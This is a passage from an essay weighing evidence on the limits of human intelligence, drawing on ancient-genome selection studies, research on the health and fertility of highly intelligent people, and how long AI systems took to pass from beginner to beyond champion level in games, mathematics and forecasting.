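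The rise is hard to convert into IQ points. If the score predicts 5 per cent of the variance in IQ, a rise of 0.74 SDs corresponds to only about 2.5 points in a modern environment. But the score misses most of the variants that affect IQ. If genetic differences account for half the variance in IQ and selection affected the missing variants equally, the total would be ten times as large, or about 25 points. Nobody knows where in this range the true figure lies, and even the lower figure assumes that the variants had the same effects in the past.

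### Reading old genomes with modern predictors

That assumption is doubtful. The largest of the three increases was in the score for household income, yet hunter-gatherers had no household income in the modern sense. For most of the period, neither they nor the early farmers had schools or written tests. Selection must have acted on something else affected by the same variants, which Akbari and colleagues could not identify. Many of the variants associated with higher test scores and more schooling are also associated with a lower risk of traits linked to type 2 diabetes. Selection could therefore have favoured a healthier metabolism and raised the cognitive scores as a side effect.

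They also tested a genetic score for brain volume and found no sign of selection on it. This is evidence against the idea that brains grew steadily during this period, though brain volume is only weakly related to intelligence.

*Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* (Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, 2021) explains more generally why a variant's effect may not carry over from one society to another. Culture can hide, reveal or reverse a genetic effect. For example, a variant that helps children sit still might lead to more schooling in a country with classrooms but make no difference in a band of hunters.

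Imperfect correction for ancestry could also create a false rise in the schooling score. Akbari and colleagues tested for this by repeating the analysis with genetic effects measured in East Asians, whose population history is unrelated to that of ancient Europeans. The rise was still clear, and it also appeared, with weaker evidence, when they used effects measured within families. The rise is therefore probably real, but its meaning is uncertain because neither check shows what the variants did thousands of years ago.

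Piffer and Kirkegaard (2024), in *Evolutionary Trends of Polygenic Scores in European Populations*, report a similar trend, with selection for higher polygenic scores for schooling and IQ in Europe over 12,000 years. Piffer (2025), in *Directional Selection and Evolution of Polygenic Traits in Eastern Eurasia*, looked for selection on the same traits in 1,245 ancient genomes from further east. Both studies also rely on modern predictors, so the same problem of interpretation applies.

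Some people have drawn much stronger conclusions, such as Kirkegaard's claim that hunter-gatherers were "apparently much duller than the farmers". *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), an essay on Anthropology.net, quotes this claim and argues that the methods geneticists use to remove bias from these scores undermine attempts to use the scores to explain differences in average test results between racial groups.

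### Unfinished, or following a moving target?

If the variants did affect ability in the past, people 10,000 years ago were not at a hard ceiling or a local optimum. But their descendants' scores may have risen either because selection was continuing a long-term increase in intelligence, or because farming and larger settlements had changed the balance between its benefits and drawbacks.

The second explanation has some support. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist Hawks (2026) sees the results as evidence that human evolution has accelerated. Akbari and colleagues also infer that selection often changed in strength or direction. About a third of the favoured variants they examined were new mutations that were roughly ten times older than they would be if selection had always favoured them as strongly. However, these findings cover all kinds of traits, and the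 clearest cases of selection on single variants mostly involve immunity and metabolism.

Selection can also reverse direction. Akbari and colleagues cite evidence from Iceland that selection has lowered the genetic score for schooling over the past century. Even a weak reversal can matter. If people with scores one SD higher had 2 per cent fewer children, the average would fall by 0.02 SDs per generation, which would erase the 0.63 SDs gained over 10,000 years in about 32 generations, or 900 years.

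The reversal shows that selection need not favour a trait just because people find it useful. It doesn't mean that higher intelligence has become biologically harmful, since people who spend longer in education often have fewer children and have them later, partly by choice. Better schooling can raise test scores while the genetic score falls, much as Dutch test scores rose without any comparable genetic change.

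### The first species to start a civilisation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a different reason to doubt that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. He suggests that humans may be close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. They filled that role because they got there first, not because they were ideally suited to it.

The argument depends on evolution being much slower than technological development. If intelligence rises gradually until a species can start a civilisation, technology then develops too quickly for the species to evolve much further. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 7 million years ago, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. If intelligence had risen steadily since the split, less than 0.2 per cent of the rise would have come after farming began.

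Humans may have been capable of farming long before they started. Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and an ice age lasted from roughly 115,000 to 12,000 years ago. After it ended, people in several isolated parts of the world began farming within a few thousand years of one another. A stable climate that allowed farming is a much more likely explanation than all these groups becoming more intelligent at about the same time.

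This delay weakens the argument only a little if ability was rising steadily. Even if all the progress since the split happened in the last 2 million years, the 115,000 years since the start of the ice age would account for about 6 per cent of it. But if the disadvantages of greater ability had come to balance the advantages long before, human ability could have levelled off well above what farming required. A civilisation may also need a large population and a store of inherited knowledge, in which case the date it began is weaker evidence of how intelligent individuals were.

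Bostrom's argument is still a good reply to the assumption that evolution stopped at the highest possible level of intelligence. The first species to build a civilisation need not be near the limit. But the argument doesn't show how much higher intelligence could go. Suppose that building a civilisation requires an intelligence of 100 on some scale, and the first species to do it has 101. Its early discoveries would be the same whether the highest possible intelligence was 105 or 100,000.

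## Costs and benefits found in people of very high intelligence

If people had already reached the point where more intelligence does harm, we would expect the most intelligent people to show it, perhaps by being ill more often, enjoying their lives less or having fewer children. Some studies have found high rates of mental illness and allergies among highly intelligent people, but the best-known ones recruited their subjects through a club for people with high IQs, whose members may not be typical of highly intelligent people.

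### Surveys of Mensa members

Mensa is a society for people who have scored in the top 2 per cent on an approved intelligence test. Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues (2018), in *High intelligence*, asked 3,715 American members about their health and compared the answers with national surveys. Among members, 26.8 per cent reported a diagnosed mood disorder, against 9.5 per cent of the public, and 20.0 per cent reported an anxiety disorder, against 10.9 per cent. Members also reported higher rates of immune conditions, with 33.2 against 10.6 per cent for environmental allergies, 15.4 against 7.4 per cent for asthma, and 14.7 against 8.0 per cent for autoimmune diseases. Karpinski and colleagues suggest that a "hyper brain" reacts too strongly to its surroundings, and that the resulting stress disturbs the immune system.

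Mensa members are an unusual sample of very intelligent people. Only about one in 100 of the Americans who would qualify belongs to the society. To join, a person must take an IQ test. Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022) point out in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health* that children often take one because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem. Only 20 to 25 per cent of the members invited to take the survey responded.

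This kind of selection could explain the whole result for mood disorders. Suppose that highly intelligent people have mood disorders at the national rate of 9.5 per cent, but that those with a disorder are 3.5 times as likely as those without one to join Mensa and answer the survey. About 27 per cent of respondents would then have a mood disorder, even though intelligence had no effect on the risk.

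The national figures were also a poor match for some of the questions. The 6.7 per cent figure for depression counts people who had an episode within a year, while a member diagnosed decades earlier might still have reported the condition. The most striking result, that members were 42 times as likely to have a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome, depends on a national rate of only 0.026 per cent. For all autism diagnoses together, the rate was 1.2 per cent among members, compared with 1.0 per cent nationally.

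*Bright, but allergic and neurotic?* (2022) repeated the survey with 615 Mensa members in five European countries. Depression and anxiety were again much more common than in the general population, but asthma, allergies and autoimmune diseases were not. Members who recalled scoring in the top 1 per cent had no more conditions than those in the top 2 per cent, but this only compares people just above IQ 130 with people just above 135.

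Studies of children have the same weakness. *Developmental Trajectory of Depressive Symptoms from Early Childhood through High School* found depressive symptoms in 49 per cent of 420 French children with IQs of 130 or more, but their families had sought help from organisations for the gifted. *High Cognitive Ability and Mental Health* describes a meta-analysis of nine studies in which gifted young people had fewer anxiety disorders than others and about as much depression.

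### Testing whole populations

Williams and colleagues used data from UK Biobank instead of Mensa. They compared 16,137 people who scored more than two SDs above the British average with 236,273 who scored within two SDs of it. The table shows their results beside those from Mensa. A figure above 1 means that the condition was more common among highly intelligent people. The Mensa figures are ratios of risks, while the UK Biobank figures are ratios of odds (the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it).

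| Condition | American Mensa | European Mensa | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 3.85 | 4.38 | No clear difference |
| Generalised anxiety | 5.74 | 3.82 | 0.69 |
| Asthma | 2.08 | Not raised | Not raised |
| Food allergies | 2.59 | Not raised | 1.33 (with other allergies) |

The able group in UK Biobank also had less post-traumatic stress disorder (odds ratio 0.67), perhaps partly because they had experienced fewer traumatic events. They were slightly less neurotic and felt less isolated. But UK Biobank's members are volunteers too, and they took the tests between ages 40 and 69, when illness could already have lowered some people's scores.

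Military records solve both problems, at least for men. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) linked the scores of 272,351 Norwegian men on army tests taken at about 18 to their family doctors' diagnoses at ages 36 to 40. The sample included nearly 96 per cent of eligible men. About 30 per cent of the men in the lowest of nine ability bands had a diagnosed mental disorder, and the share fell steadily to 10 per cent in the highest band, which covers roughly the top 4 per cent.

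Family background explains only part of this. When Nordmo and colleagues compared brothers, each step up the nine bands still went with 10 per cent lower odds of a diagnosis. A man who scored 15 IQ points above his brother would have had about 19 per cent lower odds. Able men may be less willing to see a doctor, but that would have to leave a great deal of illness undiagnosed to reverse the pattern. The high rates of depression and anxiety among Mensa members are repeatable, but they don't seem to hold for able people in general.

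### Bipolar disorder

Bipolar disorder, in which people swing between elation and despair, is the main possible exception. *Excellent school performance at age 16 and risk of adult bipolar disorder* (2010) followed everyone who finished compulsory schooling in Sweden between 1988 and 1997. Pupils with the best grades were later about four times as likely as average pupils to be hospitalized with the disorder, according to Mind Hacks' *The ups and downs of smouldering talent* (2010). But good grades depend on effort and temperament as well as intelligence, and these may themselves be linked to bipolar disorder.

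In *Is bipolar disorder more common in highly intelligent people?*, Gale, Batty and colleagues (2013) used the intelligence test scores of 1,049,607 Swedish conscripts. Over about 23 years, 3,174 of the men went into hospital with bipolar disorder, and the risk fell steadily as IQ rose. But when the researchers counted only the 817 men who had no other psychiatric diagnosis, men in the top IQ band (about 125 and above) had a 24 per cent higher risk than men with average scores, and men with the best vocabulary scores had a 60 per cent higher risk.

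Even if the 24 per cent increase is real, it amounts to only about two extra cases per 10,000 men. It could also result from how Gale and colleagues sorted the cases. Able men with bipolar disorder are less likely to have other disorders, so a larger share of their cases counts as "pure". For example, bipolar disorder might affect 30 in 10,000 average men, with 8 pure cases, and 25 in 10,000 able men, with 10 pure cases. Able men would then have a lower risk of the disorder overall but a 25 per cent higher risk of its pure form.

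Nordmo and colleagues found that the odds of a diagnosis in the category that includes bipolar disorder fell by about 6 per cent with each step up in ability band, the weakest trend of any condition. They found no clear rise in the odds at the top of the ability range. The higher risk reported in the most able men has therefore not replicated well, though intelligence seems to protect people less from bipolar disorder than from other mental illnesses.

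### Short-sightedness, allergies and autism

The best-supported physical drawback is short-sightedness. In UK Biobank, the able group had 1.93 times the odds of being short-sighted. If 30 per cent of average people were short-sighted, about 45 per cent of the able group would be. Reading and other close work seem to raise the risk, but adjusting for education reduced the odds ratio only to 1.75. The adjustment probably leaves in some of the effect of reading, because people with the same education can still differ in how much they read. Williams and colleagues also cite evidence that some genes affect both intelligence and eyesight. Glasses correct most of the harm.

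The results for allergies are less consistent. Karpinski and colleagues describe a survey of more than 400 students in the top 0.01 per cent for reasoning ability, about half of whom reported allergies, asthma or other immune conditions. In another study, 44 per cent of children with IQs above 160 had allergies, compared with 20 per cent of children of the same age. The increase in UK Biobank was much smaller, with odds ratios of 1.13 for allergies overall and 1.25 for eczema. Able people may report more allergies because they notice symptoms more readily or have better access to doctors.

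Autism has a small genetic link with higher intelligence. In 2016 Clarke and others calculated a genetic score for autism risk in 9,863 people from the general population, and those with higher scores did slightly better on cognitive tests. The result replicated in a second sample, with a correlation of about 0.07 in each. With a correlation that weak, people three standard deviations above average in intelligence would have genetic scores for autism just 0.2 standard deviations above average. Most people in these samples had no autism diagnosis, so common variants that contribute to autism can raise ability without causing the condition. Among children diagnosed with autism, more than half score 85 or below on IQ tests.

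### Disorders as the price of intelligence

Some researchers think certain inherited disorders persist because the genetic variants behind them also raise intelligence. The University of Glasgow's *Scientists discover link between childhood IQ and bipolar disorder* (2015) suggests that serious mood disorders may be a drawback that came with human intelligence, creativity and verbal skill. The Swedish and Norwegian results don't fit a simple version of this idea, because men with higher scores had less bipolar disorder overall.

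A trade-off limited to verbal ability is more plausible. *Genetic risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is linked to specific types* (Dolan, 2026) reports that genetic risk for conditions such as schizophrenia is associated with worse problem-solving but more acquired knowledge. Gale's vocabulary test, which asked for synonyms, measured acquired knowledge. But the link between genetic risk and knowledge could also arise without a biological trade-off, for example if the risk variants make people more inclined to read.

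In 2006 Gregory Cochran, Jason Hardy and Henry Harpending made the most disputed proposal of this kind, that Tay-Sachs disease and several other disorders had become common among Ashkenazi Jews as a by-product of selection for intelligence in medieval Europe. They argued that people with one copy of the Tay-Sachs variant are more intelligent and used to have more children, although children with two copies die young. Critics answer that the Ashkenazi population descends from a small number of founders, and that chance can make harmful variants common in such a group.

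About one Ashkenazi Jew in 30 carries a Tay-Sachs variant. Carriers would need only about 1.7 per cent more surviving children than other people to keep it that common. Any small benefit could provide that, including resistance to an infection, so the variant's frequency doesn't show whether it raises intelligence. A direct test would compare the intelligence of carriers with that of their non-carrier brothers and sisters, but the 2006 paper contained no such test.

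### Is there a point where more ability stops helping?

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) found little evidence that the benefits of higher intelligence level off, which many people believe happens at an IQ of about 120. The paper used four British and American studies that had followed 48,558 people from youth. Most outcomes in work, education, health and social life had either a roughly linear relationship with ability or almost none. Allowing for a curve explained only another 0.1 per cent of the variance on average, and the few larger curves did not replicate.

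This is good evidence against a plateau at 120, because about 9 per cent of people score above that level. It is weaker evidence about IQs above 130, because so few people score that high. If all of them lost half a standard deviation of wellbeing, the drop would account for only about 0.6 per cent of the variance. *Lack of measurement invariance in mental health assessment across intelligence levels* (Czerwiński, Konarski and Atroszko, 2025) reports that Brown and colleagues treated anything below 1 per cent as too small to matter.

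Czerwiński and colleagues reanalysed two of the American datasets and did find curved relationships between IQ and mental health. Depression fell as IQ rose, then began to rise at an IQ of about 132 in men and 126 in women. General distress stopped falling at about 115 in men and began to rise at about 123 in women. But answers to questions such as how often a person felt sad were less closely related to one another among more intelligent people, so the same total score might not mean the same amount of depression at different levels of intelligence.

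The flaw undermines the apparent rise in depression, but it also weakens questionnaire studies that found steady benefits. Nordmo's results are less vulnerable because they rest on doctors' diagnoses, although doctors also rely on what patients say about themselves.

The best evidence on achievement at the very top of the ability range comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which has followed children who scored exceptionally well on the SAT at about 13. As Hsu mentions, SMPY found that even within the top 1 per cent, higher scorers were more likely to have a patent by middle age. In *The IQ threshold hypothesis*, Stewart-Williams uses SMPY's results to argue that the threshold is a myth. Czerwiński and colleagues add that participants seem well adjusted.

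Job performance shows no threshold either. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* cites a meta-analysis in which only 5 or 6 per cent of studies found a curved relationship between ability and performance. Chance alone would produce about that many if every true relationship were straight, since researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive.

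### Number of children

Natural selection acts on numbers of descendants, so lower fertility among more intelligent people could limit the evolution of higher intelligence even if every measure of wellbeing kept improving as intelligence rose.

Czerwiński and colleagues cite research by Satoshi Kanazawa (2014) in which very intelligent people, especially women, were less inclined to become parents. In his British sample, each extra SD of childhood intelligence lowered a woman's odds of ever having a child by 21 to 25 per cent. If 80 per cent of women of average intelligence became mothers, about 75 per cent of women one SD above average would. More intelligent men also said when young that they would prefer not to have children, but they were no more likely to end up childless.

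Swedish men who scored higher on intelligence tests had more children, the opposite of the trend among British women. Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay (2019) found this by linking the test scores of conscripts born between 1951 and 1967 to birth records. The lowest-scoring men had the fewest children. The relationship was even stronger when the researchers compared brothers, so it does not simply reflect richer or more stable families.

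The most intelligent people might be at a slight disadvantage in attracting partners. Czerwiński and colleagues report that people find imaginary partners at the 90th percentile of intelligence most appealing and those at the 99th somewhat less so, partly because of worries about their social skills. But these people were rating descriptions, and the Swedish records show no sign that able men are at a disadvantage overall.

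These findings don't show how intelligence affected fertility before contraception, when people had much less control over family size. The lower fertility of more intelligent British women may reflect modern choices rather than biological harm, as may the recent fall in Iceland's average genetic score for schooling.

### How far up the evidence goes

Most of these studies provide little evidence about people more than three SDs above average. The top band starts at an IQ of about 125 in Sweden and 126 in Norway, and on a normal curve its average would be only slightly above 130. Of the 16,137 people in the UK Biobank group, we would expect about 960 to be more than three SDs above average and 22 to be more than four. Typically, one of those 22 would have a condition that affects 5 per cent of people, so even a threefold increase would be hard to detect. Short tests with low ceilings also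 make those 22 people hard to identify. The surveys of students in the top 0.01 per cent reach 3.7 SDs, but they are small and rely on family reports.

The data are therefore strong evidence against a sharp rise in illness up to about two SDs above the mean, and weaker evidence against one up to three or four, but they cannot rule out a sharp rise at six.

The health of very able people is also an uncertain guide to the health of someone whose genes had been changed to raise their intelligence. Able people today often had good childhoods and may carry fewer harmful mutations, both of which would improve their health as well as their intelligence. Raising intelligence by adding other favourable variants would not bring those health benefits.

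Side effects that grow with the size of the change, as in Hsu's model, would also be hard to spot in advance. If a harmful trait shifted by 0.1 SDs for each SD of intelligence, it would shift by only 0.3 SDs in a person three SDs above average, which is easy to miss.

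## How long machines took to pass through human levels of skill

Studies of very able people can't go beyond the most able people alive, but machines have surpassed those people at several tasks. The time a machine takes to get from a beginner's level to a champion's is another measure of the human range. If that range is the narrow band in Yudkowsky's diagram, machines should cross it soon after entering it.

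In 2020 AI Impacts published case studies of five tasks.

| Task | Human beginner's level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: rating of about 800 | 2006: rating above any person's | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956: could beat novices | 1994: drew six games with the best player | 38 |
| Go | Before 1987: better than a beginner | 2017: beat the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
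| StarCraft | 1998: could beat a new player | 2018: beat a strong professional | About 21 |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | 2012: beat a typical untrained person | 2015: beat a trained person | 3 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses ratings to date the crossing, which ends when the program Rybka reached 2902, above the human record of 2882. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. The figure of roughly forty years in AI Impacts' earlier essay covers only the climb from a rating of 1300 to 2800. The crossing's start date is uncertain because it comes from a graph with no stated source. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), programs could beat human beginners by 1967, and starting there would shorten the crossing to 39 years.

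In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994, before Tinsley withdrew because of cancer. Chinook never beat him, so the 38 years given for draughts end with the program about equal to the champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes its data as somewhat unreliable. The start date for Go is also uncertain, because Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could establish only that programs were better than beginners by 1987.

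StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its start date on conversations with people who write programs for the original 1998 game. Its end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional 5–0 at the sequel. That player seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so AlphaStar had reached a high professional level but had not necessarily passed the best player. AlphaStar's advantage also depended on how quickly the rules let it give commands.

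ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and a contestant gets five guesses at each photograph's category. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median score of 81 per cent for five untrained people. The best system of 2012 scored about 85 per cent. In 2015 another system scored 95.5 per cent, against 94.9 per cent for the better of two people who had practised. But nobody spends years training to label photographs, as grandmasters do at chess, so the three years from 2012 to 2015 may cover a much smaller part of what people could achieve than a comparison with grandmasters would.

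Poker's record is also fairly good. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years for limit hold'em, from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. But unbeatable is a higher standard than champion. The same history reports that a program had beaten a team of six professionals by about 2007, which would make the crossing ten years.

The table includes only crossings that machines had finished, or nearly finished, by 2020. Including tasks on which they were stuck partway, such as handling objects with robot hands, would make the typical crossing longer.

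Machines also spent very different amounts of time below the human range. Chess programs seem to have played at a beginner's level almost as soon as they could play. Image classifiers took at least 14 years to match an untrained person, then three more to match a trained one. This fits the distinction between abilities that everyone acquires without effort and those that take deliberate study. A poor chess program can match a human beginner because beginners play badly, but almost everyone sees well, so an image classifier has to be good to match even an untrained person. One visual task isn't enough to establish the pattern, though.

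### Distance divided by speed

A crossing time is a distance divided by a speed:

years = width of the range / rate of progress

Machines may take a long time to pass through the human range because the range is wide or because progress is slow. Chess ratings help to separate these explanations because they measure differences in skill directly. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* adds a data point in the middle of the range, a 1984 chess computer rated 1631.

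| Period | Rating at start and end | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 to 1631 | 31 |
| 1984–2006 | 1631 to 2902 | 58 |
| 2006–2020 | 2902 to 3558 | 47 |

Chess programs spent 27 of the 49 years on the lower 40 per cent of the range, because progress was slower then. They kept improving at a similar rate after passing the best people, so chess did not become much harder for machines at that point.

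Computing power is another measure of the distance. According to the Internet Chess Club, the 1957 program ran on a computer that carried out 42,000 instructions per second, and it took eight minutes per move. By 2005, a program had passed human level on a processor running at 1.2 billion cycles per second. If that processor carried out about one instruction per cycle, it was roughly 29,000 times as fast as the 1957 computer. That is almost 15 doublings in 48 years, or one every 3.2 years.

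If computers had become four times as fast every year, those 15 doublings would have taken just over seven years. But chess programs would have passed through the human range that quickly only if people had also found better algorithms much sooner. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50 per cent of chess programs' progress to computing power and the rest to better algorithms, based on test games between versions of the program Stockfish.

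### Mathematics in five years

Machines have moved through mathematics much faster. In October 2021, OpenAI reported that its system had solved about 55 per cent of a set of school word problems, while a small group of children aged 9 to 12 had solved about 60 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

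A year later, a model built by the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI model to get a perfect score (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Only seven of that year's 666 human contestants did as well, according to the Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026).

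Research is a harder test than the Olympiad, where contestants are under 20 and every problem has a known solution. In June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checking programs accepted it.

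Alpöge found the proof together with Anthropic's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore doesn't show what either could have done alone. Even so, in about five years AI systems went from performing slightly worse than primary-school children to helping solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

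### Forecasting

Forecasters estimate the probability of future events, such as a company applying to list its shares by a certain date. The forecasting site Metaculus combines the forecasts of a team of ten professionals into one, does the same for a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, and compares the two. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score for each season in which the two teams competed.

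| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −20 therefore means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they typically gave it only about 0.3 per cent less.

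The gap fell from 20 points to 0.26 in about a year, but it had not been shrinking before that. Metaculus thinks the true gap could have stayed at about 15 points through the first four seasons, with luck causing the changes between seasons. The summer result is too close to show which team is better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

On ForecastBench, a separate test, language models were forecasting better than the median member of the public by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The models may therefore have crossed the upper half of the human range in a year or two.

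The superforecasters in that comparison last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Some questions come with a prediction-market price, which combines many people's forecasts. *The copier line* found that none of 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten the prices they were shown. On those questions, a system could forecast about as well as the best people by copying the price.

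### How far past the best people?

By 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, which was 676 points above the human record. On the usual formula, the record holder, Magnus Carlsen, would score about 2 points in 100 games against it. About the same gap separates Carlsen's peak from a rating of around 2200, roughly where professional level begins. The whole human range, from 800 to 2882, is 2,082 points, so in 14 years programs had moved beyond the top of it by about a third of its width. These figures are approximate, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

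The top of the human range has also risen. Carlsen has learned from the program AlphaZero, and *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), which analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players, argues that AI has improved human play. Without machines, the human record might have been lower.

In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October, a newer version had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke. By the chess rating formula, that is a gain of 363 points in five months. The newer version had learned only by playing itself, so it didn't need examples of superhuman play.

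Some tasks leave no room for improvement beyond a certain point. *Checkmate for checkers* (Geller 2007) reported that researchers had solved draughts, proving that either side can force a draw, and that their program had become unbeatable. As in noughts and crosses, even a superintelligence could only draw against such play, though it might be better at exploiting weak opponents' mistakes. A mind far better at mathematics than RedNote's model would get the same 42 out of 42 at the olympiad. On ImageNet, a system that always recognised the right object could still lose marks, because about 6 per cent of the labels are wrong.

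Chance and missing information set limits too. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, an event has a 70 per cent chance. If p is the true chance and q is the forecast, the expected score is:

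p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Someone who says 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21, the best possible, while someone who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. On such a question, a perfect forecaster would therefore score only slightly better on average than a decent one.

*AI forecasting in 2026* gives real scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the model GPT-4.5. Nobody knows how much of the 0.081 is unavoidable. A machine could lower that score by finding relevant information that people miss, but not by reasoning better about truly random events. If bots stop improving soon after they match professionals, they may have reached the limit of what anyone can predict.

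Forecasting also has no fixed scale like the one for chess. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. A forecaster's score is meaningful only when compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions.

### Above and below people at once

The same generation of models that did well at mathematics could fail at things almost anyone can do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 17 visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6 per cent and scored zero on 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and programming, got 3.5 per cent.

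Newer models do much better on easy questions, but not reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used 544 questions that most people can answer, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

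Part of the drop would occur even if errors were random, because a system that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. People also slip on easy questions, so a fair comparison would require the same consistency from them. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong, which makes it useful for finding weaknesses but a poor guide to how common they are. An exam built from problems that people get wrong, such as multiplying large numbers in their heads, would make people look unreliable too.

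These results make it hard to give a date when machines enter or leave the human range as a whole, so crossing times make sense only for individual tasks. A model can be worse than nearly everyone at counting loops and better than nearly everyone at olympiad problems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of mixture strange intelligence.

### Wide range or slow progress?

AI Impacts concluded from the early cases that the range of human skill is not narrow. Board games support this for machines built to play one game, since those programs took decades to go from beginner to champion. Mathematics and forecasting seem to suggest that the range is narrow, but resources were also growing much faster by then.

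Machines took 49 years to pass through the human range in chess and about five in mathematics, so in years the chess range looks ten times as wide. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about four- or fivefold a year up to 2024. At fourfold a year, it would have grown about a thousandfold from 2021 to 2026, which is ten doublings. Chess took about 15 doublings, so by this measure its range is only one and a half times as wide. The comparison is rough, because the chess figure is for the computer that played the games and the mathematics figure is for training the models, and better algorithms helped with both. But it suggests that faster growth in computing power explains much of the difference in years.

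Bostrom predicted that machines would take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range and, by comparison, very little time to cross it. Mathematical word problems fit this fairly well. Counting from the start of AI research in the 1950s, machines took about 65 years to match schoolchildren and only about five more to reach research-level mathematics. Chess shows the opposite pattern. One reason may be that a chess program needs only the rules of the game, while a word problem also requires language and everyday knowledge. Once a machine has such general abilities, specialised skills may come quickly. AI Impacts had noted that general intelligence might behave differently from skill at a single game.

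However, language models learn from human writing that ranges from school textbooks to research papers, so they get the methods of the best mathematicians along with everyone else's. This advantage could speed them through the human range even if it is wide. It would help less beyond that range, where there is nothing written to learn from, but progress wouldn't have to stop there. Go programs improved by playing themselves, and mathematical systems can learn from computer-checked proofs.

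The time machines took to improve doesn't measure the difference between two people's brains. Chess programs became champions by examining vast numbers of positions, while a grandmaster examines few and relies on recognising patterns. Programs took about 22 years to go from a rating of 1631 to 2882, but we can't infer from this how much a human brain would have to change to improve as much, or how much of the improvement practice alone could achieve. Machines also acquire skills in a different order from people. They proved difficult theorems before they could reliably count loops, so a task that was easy for machines to master may still require an exceptional human brain.

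This hardly matters for predicting machine progress. Crossing times are direct evidence about development effort. But the effort needed depends on the methods and resources of the time, so a crossing that took decades in the twentieth century is weak evidence that a similar one would take decades now.

Comparisons with machines can also show how close the best people are to the limit of a task, and that distance varies between tasks. Tinsley could draw against a nearly perfect program, so the best human draughts player was probably near the limit. In chess, the human record is at least 676 rating points below what is possible.
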